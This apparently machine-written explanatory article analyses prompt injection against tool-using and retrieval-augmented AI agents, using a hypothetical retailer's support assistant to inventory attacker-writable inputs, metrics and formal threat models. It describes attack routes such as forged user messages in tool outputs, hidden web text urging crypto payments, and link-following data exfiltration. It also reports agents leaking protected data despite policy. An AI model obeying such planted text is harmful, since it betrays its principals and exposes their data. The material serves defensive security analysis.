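# Which inputs an attacker controls in tool-using and retrieval-augmented AI agents

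## What does an agent read, and when does an attacker control part of it?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, reads their results and calls more tools until it finishes a task. The tools may search the web, open a mailbox, query a database or move money. Much of the text they return was written by people whom neither the agent's developer nor its user knows, and the model can follow an instruction in that text as if it came from the user. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this weakness "prompt injection" and the text the attacker plants the "payload".

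Attackers can plant malicious instructions in many places. In *AI agent security*, a July 2026 news report, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. The routes ranged from Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to poisoned memory. A control point is an input that a given attacker can write to, wholly or in part; many papers call it an injection surface. Which inputs are control points depends on the attacker. If an agent reads support tickets and a payment tool's documentation, a customer can write only the tickets, and the company that supplies the tool can write only the documentation.

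### The agent loop

A hypothetical online retailer has a support assistant that its employees use to handle customers' requests. The assistant reads tickets and email, searches an internal knowledge base, fetches web pages, issues refunds through an outside provider's tool, and delegates research to a second agent. It also saves notes that it reads in later sessions (its persistent memory). The retailer that configured the assistant and the employee using it are its principals, the parties whose instructions it should follow. Customers, website owners and the refund provider are not principals.

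Suppose an employee asks the assistant to settle a complaint about a double charge. Before the model runs, the software around it assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model receives at one step. The context opens with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. It also includes the employee's request, any saved notes, and a tool description for each tool, which explains what the tool does and how to call it. The software may then search the knowledge base and add the passages that best match the request. The model then outputs a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool, such as the one that opens tickets, and the arguments for it. The software executes the call and adds the tool output, here the customer's words, to the end of the context. The model runs again on the longer context. It may fetch a page the customer linked to, consult the second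 agent or call the refund tool. The loop ends when the model writes a reply to the employee instead of making another call.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, describes the same cycle in six steps. Its loop returns to the optional retrieval step after every tool result, so retrieved passages can enter late in a task as well as at the start.

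Commercial agents follow this pattern closely. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) documents the software behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex's first request to the model includes a list of tool definitions, some of which can come from outside servers that the user has connected. After each tool call, Codex appends the output to the prompt and sends everything again, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. OpenAI chose this design for speed, since it allows the reuse of earlier computation. But it also keeps a payload that arrives in a tool output in the context at every later step, unless the conversation grows so long that Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

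### One sequence of tokens

A language model has no separate inputs for instructions and data. The software converts the whole context into one sequence of tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model computes its next output from that sequence. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes many of the vulnerabilities in language-model applications to this lack of separation. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a form.

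Developers try to restore the separation by labelling each message in the context with a role, such as "system", "developer", "user" or "tool". Each role corresponds to a level of authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. Tool messages have no authority, and the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. Tool documentation, however, is part of the list of available tools, which sits in a system or developer message. In the support assistant, the refund provider's description of its own tool could therefore arrive under a high-ranking label, although the provider is not a principal.

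A role shows where the application put a piece of text, but not always who wrote it. OpenAI defines the user role as covering what end users type and as a "catch-all" for other data the model is meant to receive. According to Bolin, Codex uses that role for a message its own software writes about the working directory.

Nothing outside the model enforces the ranking of roles. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a model "instructed to prioritize" by level of authority. The only check is the model's trained tendency to respect the roles. An operating system, by contrast, checks a user's permissions before it opens a file, regardless of how the program requesting the file behaves.

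Two studies from 2026 examined how well that tendency holds. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of language models to identify which role the model was assigning to a piece of text. The classifiers identified text written in the style of a user as user text even when it was labelled "tool". Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the measured role confusion, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest.

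Models can mistake forged text in a tool output for a message from the user, even though they have the information to tell the two apart (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*). The software marks the boundaries between messages with special tokens that message content can never contain. If an attacker types an imitation of such a marker, the software encodes it as ordinary text. A model could therefore identify the source of any passage by looking back to the last genuine marker, and a very small network could learn to do so. But in ordinary training conversations the marker, style and layout nearly always agree, so a model that relies on style or marker-like text performs just as well in training and fails only when someone forges them. Edelman and colleagues placed forged user messages in tool outputs in a simple test with five settings,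 such as email and calendar management. The attacker's task succeeded in more than 95% of attempts against every model they tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded in 72.5%. The tasks were harmless ones from the same pool as the user's own, so these figures measure confusion about who is speaking and are little evidence of whether the models would do damage.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

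In direct prompt injection, the agent's own user types the hostile instructions, as when an employee tries to talk the support assistant out of its refund limit. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read while it works for someone else, as when a customer hides a demand for a refund in a ticket. NIST classifies an injection as direct if the attacker is the system's primary user and indirect if the attacker is a third party, in which case the primary user is often the victim.

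The second idea, from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) in *Not what you've signed up for*, is that once an application retrieves outside text, an attacker needs no access to the application and can instead write to a source it is likely to retrieve. Until then, researchers had mostly pictured prompt injection as something users did to their own chatbot. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat assistant, on code-completion engines and on applications they built around GPT-4. In one demonstration, they used the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page on screen, and instructions invisible to a human visitor still influenced the model. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on real products but did not establish how often it would work.

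The same paper classifies the ways an attacker can deliver a payload. The attacker can leave it where an agent may retrieve it, such as on a web page pushed up the search rankings or in comments in a public code repository. The attacker can also send it directly to the target, for instance in an email that an assistant processes automatically. A small payload can direct the model to fetch a larger one from elsewhere, so an attacker with room for only one sentence in a ticket can get the model to read a whole web page that the attacker controls.

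One route is hard to classify as direct or indirect injection. An attacker's website can slip a payload into text that a visitor copies and then pastes into a chat. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, define direct injection by where the text arrives, such as a user message, which would make the pasted payload direct. By NIST's test it would be indirect, because the attacker is a third party and the user passes on the payload unknowingly. Sources also disagree about retrieved documents. Greshake and colleagues count poisoned files in a retrieval system as indirect injection, while Wang and colleagues put them in a separate category, supply-chain injection, together with poisoned training data. It is safer to name the control point and the attacker than to rely on either label.

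### From planted text to harm

Researchers usually summarise an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal. This figure can obscure four separate questions: whether the attacker can write to the input, whether the agent will read it, whether the agent will comply, and whether harm follows.

Whether an attacker can write to an input depends on the system around the model. NIST uses the term "resource control" for the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model will take in at run time. Anyone with an email account can write to the support assistant's inbox. Only staff can add text to its knowledge base, though customers' words can get in if staff paste them. Experiments generally assume what the attacker can write to, and their assumptions differ. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker can replace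 the entire content of one outside source but cannot see the system prompt or the user's request. Dong and colleagues assume the attacker can influence some document related to the task but not the tools or their schemas.

Attackers are already targeting agents outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The existence of these pages does not establish how many agents visited them or how many paid.

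Delivery means that the planted text reaches the model's context. It can easily fail, for example if the assistant answers a ticket without opening the attached file or the search returns other passages. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) reports results for AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while their tools' outputs contain an attacker's text. One attack on the model Qwen3-235B succeeded in 96% of attempts on the Slack tasks and 33% on the office tasks. The paper attributes this difference to office tasks being longer and involving more tools, which gives the agent more chances to skip the planted text. That is plausible, though the task sets also differ in other ways.

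Some tests ensure that the payload reaches the model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) starts each attempt at the model turn right after the payload has appeared in a tool output. The result is a conditional ASR, the success rate among only those attempts in which the payload was delivered. Suppose an attacker sends the support assistant 200 emails, and the assistant opens 80 of them and issues the refund for 40. The ASR is 20% and the conditional ASR is 50%. The ASR is a better measure of how often this attacker gets a refund, while the conditional ASR is a better measure of how the model behaves once it has read the message.

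Studies use different rules to decide whether an agent has complied with an attacker. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts a success only if the attacker's target string appears in the arguments of a tool call; repeating the string in a reply does not count. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict count, which requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right arguments, and a relaxed one that also includes failed attempts. If the support assistant tried to send the refund the attacker wanted but mistyped the account number, only the relaxed count would include the attempt.

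A refusal can also be ambiguous, since a model may refuse a request because it came from someone other than the user or because it would refuse that request from anyone. To distinguish these, Edelman and colleagues also issued the same malicious AgentDojo tasks openly as the user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks when the user issued them and 29.7% when they arrived as forged user messages in a tool output. The similar rates suggest that the model objected to the tasks themselves and that their source had little effect, so the second figure alone could overstate its resistance to injections.

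An agent's unsafe action may not cause harm. Dong and colleagues found that models copied protected personal details into tool calls in 40 of 90 sessions in which an explicit policy restricted the use of those details, but the profiles were synthetic and the experimenters captured each call before it reached a tool. In a real deployment, software between the model and the tool might have blocked the calls. To steal data, an agent must both retrieve it and send it to the attacker, and it may do only one. When Chen and colleagues attacked an agent running on the model MiniMax-M2.7, it retrieved the private data in 75% of cases and sent it to the attacker in 45%. A refund tool with a limit of 20 dollars caps the loss from each call, however compliant the assistant is. The user may also notice the attack. In the banking tasks of *Will the User Ever Know?*, the attack on Qwen3-235B succeeded 89%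 of the time but stayed covert in only 44%, because the agent often mentioned the extra action in its final reply.

All four answers can change with the control point, even when the payload stays the same. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put identical text in tool outputs and in tool descriptions. GPT-5.4 followed none of it in the outputs but between 18% and 41% of it in the descriptions, depending on the task set. The result for tool outputs also depends on the wording. Edelman and colleagues got the same model to carry out 47.8% of the malicious office tasks by placing forged user messages in tool outputs.

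## How can every attacker-writable input in an agent be found?

The same payload can fail in one input and succeed in another, so a security test that leaves out an input may miss the attack that works. A complete inventory has to cover what text reaches the model, who can write it, and what the model can do after reading it. Software engineers have long made similar inventories for ordinary programs, which they call threat modelling, and much of their method also applies to agents.

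### Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Threat modelling starts with a description of the program. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, tells engineers to identify the entry points where an attacker could interact with the program, the assets an attacker would want, and the access rights the program grants to outsiders. Engineers then draw a data-flow diagram, in which shapes represent people, programs and data stores, and arrows represent data moving between them. A trust boundary is a line drawn across an arrow where data passes between parties with different privileges. In a web shop, one boundary lies between the customer's browser, which the customer controls, and the shop's server.

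An ordinary program checks or sanitises data as it enters. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk on his work at the security company NCC Group, Brauchler (2025) argued that natural language cannot be sanitised.

NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* therefore gives a model only as much trust as the author of the least trusted text in its context, whereas a conventional diagram gives each program a fixed level of trust. A model's level can therefore fall during a task. The support assistant would have an employee's trust until it opened a ticket and a customer's trust from then on. Anything that later reads the model's output inherits the lower level. For example, a hostile product review might get a model to include an injection in its summary of the reviews, and the summary then stays in the conversation history.

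NCC Group also recommends an exercise it calls "models as threat actors". The analyst replaces every model in the diagram, or only those that receive untrusted data, with an attacker and works out what damage would follow. This assumes the worst, since models resist many injections. But an inventory that left out the inputs one model resists would be wrong as soon as the developer switched to another model.

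### Building the inventory

Finding every attacker-writable input starts with listing every string that can enter the context. The code that assembles the context is the best source for this list, because a list of tools leaves out text that the software adds by itself. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats that code as a security boundary in its own right and advises teams to model the system as it runs, "not the simplified version of design docs".

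Splitting each source into its fields helps find the inputs an attacker can write to. A ticket, for example, has a subject line, a body, attachment names and the customer's display name. An NCC Group article, *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), describes an application that joins a username, account description, balance and the user's prompt, separated by line breaks. An attacker who can put a line break in the username may be able to add a false balance. Stripping line breaks may not be enough, because a model interprets text loosely and can still treat the false balance as real.

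The next step is to trace each string back to everyone who can write to it, including people whose text reaches the agent through someone else. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), describes five kinds of attacker that can serve as a checklist: an outsider who uses the agent normally, someone who controls content it may read, a supplier of its components, an insider, and an intruder who has taken over a service it relies on. The reviewer can then note which of them could write to each string and how much effort or money that would take.

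Assigning trust to whole channels saves effort but is too coarse. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, treats retrieved text as semi-trusted and tool responses as untrusted unless the tool is known to be safe. But the support assistant's knowledge base contains customers' words wherever staff have pasted them, and its ticket tool returns whatever customers typed, even if the tool's code is safe.

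The next step is to mark every point where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. This happens when a customer's ticket enters the context of an assistant that can issue refunds, or when the assistant reads a note it saved while handling someone else's complaint. Software can carry these marks along with the data as integrity labels, which record whether an untrusted party may have influenced the data.

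Some crossings limit what an attacker can send. According to Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, an untrusted model can safely pass a number, or a choice from a fixed list, to a trusted one as long as ordinary code validates it. If the refund tool returned only an amount and a status code, a hostile provider could falsify the amount but could not add instructions. It could add them if the tool also returned a free-text "message" field.

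The last step is to find indirect paths by checking whether anything the agent or its software writes, such as files, notes, logs, summaries and error messages, can return to a context later. For example, if a page fails to load and the retailer's own software repeats the page's title in its error message, the site owner's words reach the model through that message.

An indirect path can run through documents that the agent itself wrote. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described on his weblog a flaw that Håkon Måløy found in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in a source document could get Copilot to copy them into the document it was drafting. That document could then spread them to others, even after the attacker's original was gone. A diagram that treated the company's own drafts as trusted would miss this path.

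Summaries belong on the list too. Willison reports that during an OpenAI training run, a model summarizing its own work to save space added instructions to adopt a new persona. No attacker was involved, and OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour, but the instructions entered the context of the next step. Each path found can expose another, so the search should continue until a full pass finds no new ones.

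### Connecting inputs to actions

A control point matters only if it can influence something harmful. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. Brauchler's talk arranges the two in a matrix, with an example that has four sources and three sinks:

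| Sink | User profile | Account descriptions | Document database | User's context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the user | – | Conversation poisoning | Conversation poisoning | – |
| Formatted text in the interface | – | Conversation exfiltration | Conversation exfiltration | – |
| Tool that writes internal configuration | Excessive agency | Excessive agency | – | Excessive agency |

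Poisoning here means changing what the model tells the user, and exfiltration means sending the conversation to an outsider. Excessive agency means the model can do things that the person steering it has no right to do. The user's own profile and messages have no entry in the top two rows, presumably because users who manipulate their own replies harm nobody else, but they have one in the bottom row because an ordinary user should not be able to change the configuration.

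The middle row is easy to overlook because it involves no tool call. Many chat interfaces load any image that a reply refers to. If the image's address points to an attacker's server and contains text from the conversation, displaying the reply sends that text to the attacker. The 2024 NCC Group article cites an attack of this kind on Google's Bard that began with a malicious Google document. The list of sinks must therefore include whatever the software does with the model's reply.

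An agent can also combine tools in ways its developer never planned. Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group, argues that an analyst must consider every combination, and seven tools have 128, counting the empty one. The group's method, toxic flow analysis, builds a graph of possible tool sequences and labels each tool by how trusted its output is, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. Software searches the graph for dangerous sequences.

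Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a number for how exposed an agent is. On a graph *G* of permitted influences, let *U* be the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions. The privilege-escalation distance is the length of the shortest path from any input to any action:

PED = min dist<sub>G</sub>(*u*, π), for *u* in *U* and π in Π

In the support assistant, a ticket enters the context and the context determines the refund call, so the distance is 2. The path is longer when a customer's words reach the model through a knowledge-base article. Distance is useful for finding the most direct route but is a poor guide to the easiest one, because it normally counts every step equally, even if one step needs an employee to copy a paragraph and another is performed automatically by software.

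### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quicker test for the risk of data theft. An agent is at risk if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A single tool can supply all three. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public issues filed by anyone, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data.

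The support assistant meets all three conditions, although it has no tool for sending email. Customers write its tickets, it reads other customers' records, and it can fetch a web address that contains private data. Restricting the addresses it can fetch helps, but the restriction has to be tight. Claude's page-fetching tool accepted only addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned, or a previously fetched page had linked to. Willison recounted in 2026 that Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its user's name by following the links. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

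The test misses attacks that don't leak data. For example, a ticket can trick the assistant into paying a false refund without using private data or sending the attacker a message. In his *Prompt injection* series, Willison acknowledged this gap in November 2025 and welcomed Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) as a way to fill it. Under this rule, an agent without human supervision should be able to do no more than two of three things within one session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally.

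Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that combining untrusted input with the power to change things can cause harm even without private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and its researcher Mick Ayzenberg explained that the second property covers any sensitive system. A refund tool counts as a sensitive system on that reading, so the support assistant would still have all three properties even if the retailer removed every outward channel.

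For such an agent, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check, but warns that users may approve requests blindly. In a 2026 Anthropic study that Willison discussed, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command when it replaced one of their usual permission prompts.

Both tests apply to an agent as a whole and do not identify which input an attacker would use. They can also miss a danger that builds up over several sessions. Starting a new session clears the context, but if the assistant loads a note it wrote after reading a hostile ticket, the new session contains untrusted input from its first step.

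### The support assistant's inventory

The table below applies the procedure to the support assistant. The retailer is hypothetical, so the costs are estimates. The assistant keeps all text in one context and can use every tool at any time, so anything it reads can influence any later refund, page fetch, request to the second agent, saved note or reply. The inputs differ mainly in when that influence begins and how long it lasts.

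| Input | Who can write to it | Cost to the attacker | Actions it can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The retailer's developers | A developer's login | All, in every session |
| Employee's request | The employee; customers whose words the employee pastes | A staff login; for a customer, a message worth pasting | All, in that session |
| Ticket text and attachments | Any customer | A customer account | All, once the assistant opens them |
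| Customer's display name | Any customer | A customer account, with little room for text | All, in any session that loads the customer's record |
| Email | Anyone | An email account | All, once the assistant opens the message |
| Knowledge-base passages | Staff; customers whose words staff paste | A staff login; for a customer, a complaint that staff copy | All, in any session whose search returns the passage |
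| Web pages | Site owners; people who post on the site | A cheap website and a link in a ticket | All, after the fetch |
| Refund tool's description | The refund provider | A contract with the retailer, or a break-in at the provider | All, in every session, from the first step |
| Refund tool's output | The provider; customers, if it repeats their order comments | As above; for a customer, one purchase | All, after the call |
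| Second agent's report | The second agent's operator; owners of pages it reads | A page that its search finds | The second agent's own tool calls, then all of the assistant's |
| Saved notes | The assistant, under the influence of anything in its context | One successful injection in an earlier session | All, in every session that loads the note |
| Summaries of long conversations | The assistant, as above | Text that survives condensing | All, for the rest of the session |
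| Error messages and logs | The retailer's software, repeating other people's text | A malformed file name or page title | All, after the assistant reads them |

A single customer can write to eleven of these thirteen inputs, directly or through someone else. The exceptions are the system prompt and the refund tool's description. If the retailer filtered only ticket text, the customer could still attack through the other ten inputs.

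An attack can fail even when the attacker can easily write to the input. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and extract a secret from it, and about 6,000 attempts failed, according to Willison. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with explicit instructions not to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email. This is good evidence that the secret was hard to steal by email, but the test covered only one goal and one set of instructions, so it is weak evidence about attacks with other goals, such as refunds.

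The last column would change if the retailer divided the work between two models. In what Brauchler calls the gatekeeper pattern, one model handles the employee's requests and can issue refunds, while another reads untrusted text and has no sensitive tools. Ordinary code shows the second model's answer to the employee and gives the first model only a placeholder. A hostile ticket could then not influence a refund call directly, but it could still produce a misleading summary, which might lead the employee to request a refund.

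### Reading the code and tracing runs

Developers can draw up the inventory at design time, from code and configuration, or observe what enters the context while the agent runs.

Software can do part of the design-time work. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that marks values such as function parameters and model outputs as untrusted. The scanner builds a graph of how data moves through the code and checks whether those values can reach dangerous operations, such as running a system command. If the code appears to sanitise a value before it reaches the operation, the scanner multiplies the finding's confidence score by 0.2.

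*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) applied a related analysis to 67 agent code repositories. The analysis located 23,866 potentially sensitive operations in under an hour and found evidence that an agent-facing or external value could influence 41% of them. The other 59% may still be unsafe, because the analysis follows only local connections and is weaker for JavaScript and TypeScript than for Python. A connection is also not necessarily a vulnerability. Cui reproduced 22 behaviours and found that one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and existing safeguards covered the other 20.

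Code also leaves out facts about the deployment. Cui's analysis does not infer which identities and permissions a running system has, so it could not show who may edit the retailer's knowledge base. Reading the code would not reveal that staff paste complaints into articles either, so someone has to ask the staff.

Tracing catches habits like that one. A tester can put a different harmless marker in each input, use the assistant normally for a few weeks, and search the recorded contexts for the markers. If a marker planted in a ticket turns up in a knowledge-base passage, the tester has found a path that was missing from the diagram. *Beyond Pattern Matching* proposes an automatic version, not yet tested, in which each string carries a record of its origin and the software checks that record before a tool call. This version doesn't require analyzing the whole program, but it detects violations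 only on the path that a run takes, so it would miss a rare error message or a note that the assistant won't reread until next month.

The model itself also makes tracing harder, because when it paraphrases a ticket, the marker disappears and the new text has no record of its origin. The safe course is to follow NCC Group's rule and attribute everything the model writes to the least trusted author in its context, although this marks a lot of harmless text as suspect.

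The two methods work best together, and toxic flow analysis accepts both kinds of information. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* likewise recommends documenting data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during design, then using logs to refine the protections. Traces can reveal paths to add to the inventory, but a path's absence from the traces is no reason to delete its row. A row should be deleted only when a change to the code or to someone's permissions has closed the path.

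## How can an attacker's control be specified formally?

An inventory lists the inputs an attacker can write to, but two testers using the same inventory can still run very different experiments. One might add a sentence to the end of a support ticket, while the other replaces the whole ticket with text tuned against the assistant's defences. Several recent papers define symbols for these choices, and their definitions combine into a single notation.

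### Payload, location and success

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a benchmark of injection attacks, divide the context at step *t* into four parts:

*C<sub>t</sub>* = (system, user, agent<sub>*t*</sub>, environment<sub>*t*</sub>)

The system part contains the developer's rules, and the user part contains the authorised user's request. The agent part contains the history of the model's own messages and proposed actions. The environment part contains everything from outside, including tool outputs, retrieved documents, email and web pages.

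This division is based on where text comes from, which may not match the text's role label in the context. In the agent that Zhao and colleagues tested, the software labels group chat messages "user", but the researchers count them as environment text because any member of the group can write them. The refund provider's tool description belongs in the environment part for the same reason. Text that an agent carries over from earlier sessions needs its own place. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two parts for it, one for long-term memory and one for tasks the agent has scheduled for itself.

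Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, describe an attack as a payload plus a location, and a location as an input plus a position within it:

attack = (*c*, *x*, *p*)

Here *c* is the payload, *x* is the input, and *p* is the start, middle or end of that input. If a customer ends a ticket with a demand for a refund, *c* is the demand, *x* is the body of the ticket and *p* is the end. Because the payload and location are separate, an experimenter can move the same text from one input to another and attribute any change in the result to the move.

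The attacker also has a goal, *g*. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) distinguishes goals that require an extra tool call from goals that only change the arguments of a call the agent would make anyway. For example, the assistant might issue a refund when the employee asked only for a summary, or it might send a requested refund to the attacker's account. Removing the refund tool during summaries would prevent the unrequested refund but not the redirected one, because the employee's own task needs the tool.

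Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the payload affected the run, τ, and the attacker's goal was met:

success(τ) = influence(τ) × goal(τ)

Each factor is 0 or 1. Suppose a customer who was charged twice plants a demand for a refund in a ticket. If the assistant issues the refund only because the employee asked for it, the goal factor is 1 and the influence factor is 0, so the attack doesn't count.

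The payload's influence is harder to observe than whether the attacker's goal was met. Zhao and colleagues had a language model judge each recorded run and checked its verdicts against evidence such as sent emails and transaction records. A more direct method is to repeat the task without the payload. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) does this for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The paper calls the attacker's answer "newly induced" only if it appears with the planted passages and not without them. This comparison is needed because the attacker's target can appear without an attack. In one of the paper's tests, adding a filter called TrustRAG raised the number of answers containing the target by 12 in 100 with no passages planted. An agent's behaviour also varies from run to run, so a tester needs several clean runs to estimate how often the goal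 occurs without an attack.

The definition also depends on what the user has authorised. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, point out that an instruction to delete a file can be legitimate or hostile depending on who gave it and what the task is. If an employee tells the assistant to do whatever a ticket asks, the employee has authorised it to act on a customer's demand for a refund in that ticket. He and colleagues exclude cases in which the user leaves a decision entirely to text an attacker can edit, such as a request to complete every item in a shared to-do list. Obeying the list can still cause losses, but the model is doing what its user asked.

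### Specifying the attacker

A specification has to state which payloads and locations an attacker can choose from. Six entries cover the main differences among published threat models. The last column shows each entry for an attacker who owns a web page that the support assistant may fetch.

| Entry | What to state | Owner of one web page |
|---|---|---|
| Writable inputs | Which inputs the attacker can change | That page |
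| Operation | Whether the attacker can append text, replace the input or fill one field | Replace the page |
| Amount | How much text, or how many changes | As much as the fetch tool returns |
| Timing | When the attacker writes, and when the agent reads | Any time before a fetch |
| Persistence | How long the attacker or the payload remains | Until the owner takes the page down, or longer if the assistant saves a note |
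| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the agent, task and defences | Only what is public |

Even papers on the same kind of attack differ on which inputs the attacker can write to. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) allows only tool results, which excludes the system prompt, the user's messages and tool descriptions. Siu and colleagues let attackers write to the user's prompt, tool results or memory. They also represent permissions as a graph in which an arrow means that one source may access or influence another. An analyst can use such a graph to identify the writable inputs if it includes informal routes, such as staff pasting complaints into the knowledge base.

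The permitted operation can vary even on a single benchmark. In AgentDojo, the attacker normally fills placeholders inside realistic content, such as part of an email's body, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Sakib and colleagues instead appended their payload to the end of a tool's output. Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any characters without escaping them (rewriting special characters so they aren't mistaken for formatting). This gives the attacker more freedom to forge a user message, so Edelman and colleagues' AgentDojo results are not comparable with the benchmark's usual ones.

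In *Evo-Attacker* (2026), the attacker can replace the output of one agent's tools at most *B* times in a run. The attacker sees that agent's tool calls and their results as they happen, and so can save the changes for the most useful moments. A site owner, by contrast, usually has to write the page before knowing what the assistant will do. Timing also includes the step at which the payload arrives. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* therefore defines a separate attack success rate, ASR(*d*), for a payload in the output of the *d*-th tool call.

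Persistence applies to both the attacker's access and the payload, which can outlast that access. In the threat model of Xu and colleagues, the attacker makes one change to something the agent reads and then leaves. The attacker cannot write to the agent's memory directly, so any later harm depends on the agent saving the payload. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested attacks across sessions. The October benchmark by Xu and colleagues does test them.

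An attacker's knowledge of the system can range from almost nothing to everything. Russinovich tested his defence, which subtracts a fixed vector from a model's internal activations, against three increasingly well-informed attackers. The first could only try payloads and observe the outputs, the second could reconstruct the defence from the published method, and the third had the exact vector.

### Two threat models that differ in one entry

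Omitting a single entry can make results impossible to compare. AttriGuard (He and colleagues) and the defence proposed in *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both address indirect prompt injection. In both threat models, the attacker can add text to what the agent retrieves but cannot change the system prompt or the user's request.

He and colleagues specify two levels of attacker knowledge. Their "realistic" attacker knows neither the user's task nor the defence and has to write payloads that work in many settings. Their "adaptive" attacker knows both and can watch the agent's inputs and outputs, so can keep revising a payload until it succeeds. Ying and colleagues list what the attacker can change in their threat model but do not specify what the attacker knows. Their experiments use seven hand-written attacks, none of them optimised against the defence.

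AgentVisor reduced the attack success rate to 0.65%. AttriGuard's rate was 0% against fixed attacks and 6.6% against the adaptive attacker when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5. AgentVisor's 0.65% is more comparable to the 0% than to the 6.6%, because its rate against an adaptive attacker is unknown. That rate could be much higher. In the adaptive test by He and colleagues, other defences that did well against fixed attacks had attack success rates between 29.5% and 82.0%.

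Most of the hand-written attacks were also weak. When Ying and colleagues ran them on AgentDojo without any defence, six of the seven succeeded in less than 4% of cases and the other in 45%. The attacker's knowledge therefore only partly explains the low figure, and a fair comparison would also need to use the same payloads, models and tasks.

### Integrity labels

An attacker's text can also affect inputs that the attacker cannot write to. Integrity labels track this influence. In the simplest scheme, each piece of data is labelled either trusted or untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more detailed scheme, in which the label is the set of people who could have written the data. If the assistant summarised a ticket labelled {customer} and a web page labelled {site owner}, the summary would be labelled {customer,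 site owner}.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the general rule. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, its label is

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

The symbol ⊔, called the join, combines two labels in the most cautious way. If the labels are sets of writers, the join is their union. With only the labels "trusted" and "untrusted", the result is untrusted if either source is. Some papers, including *Kairos* (2026), rank trusted data above untrusted data and take the lower label, called the meet, which gives the same result.

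Costa and colleagues apply the rule throughout the agent loop. The model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, as under NCC Group's rule. A tool's result gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may read. Any stored data the tool may change also gets that label. So an untrusted ticket can make a refund call untrusted, which can then make the customer's account record untrusted.

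The rule covers decisions as well as text. The defence in *SPA* (2026) marks any action as untrusted if untrusted data determined whether the agent would take it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls this kind of influence implicit, as opposed to explicit influence, where parts of the original text reappear in the result.

Implicit influence can affect data that the attacker never touched. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of an email search, where someone who changes the body of one email may change which email the search returns. The sender's address on the returned email is then untrusted, even though the attacker did not write it, because the attacker may have determined which address was returned.

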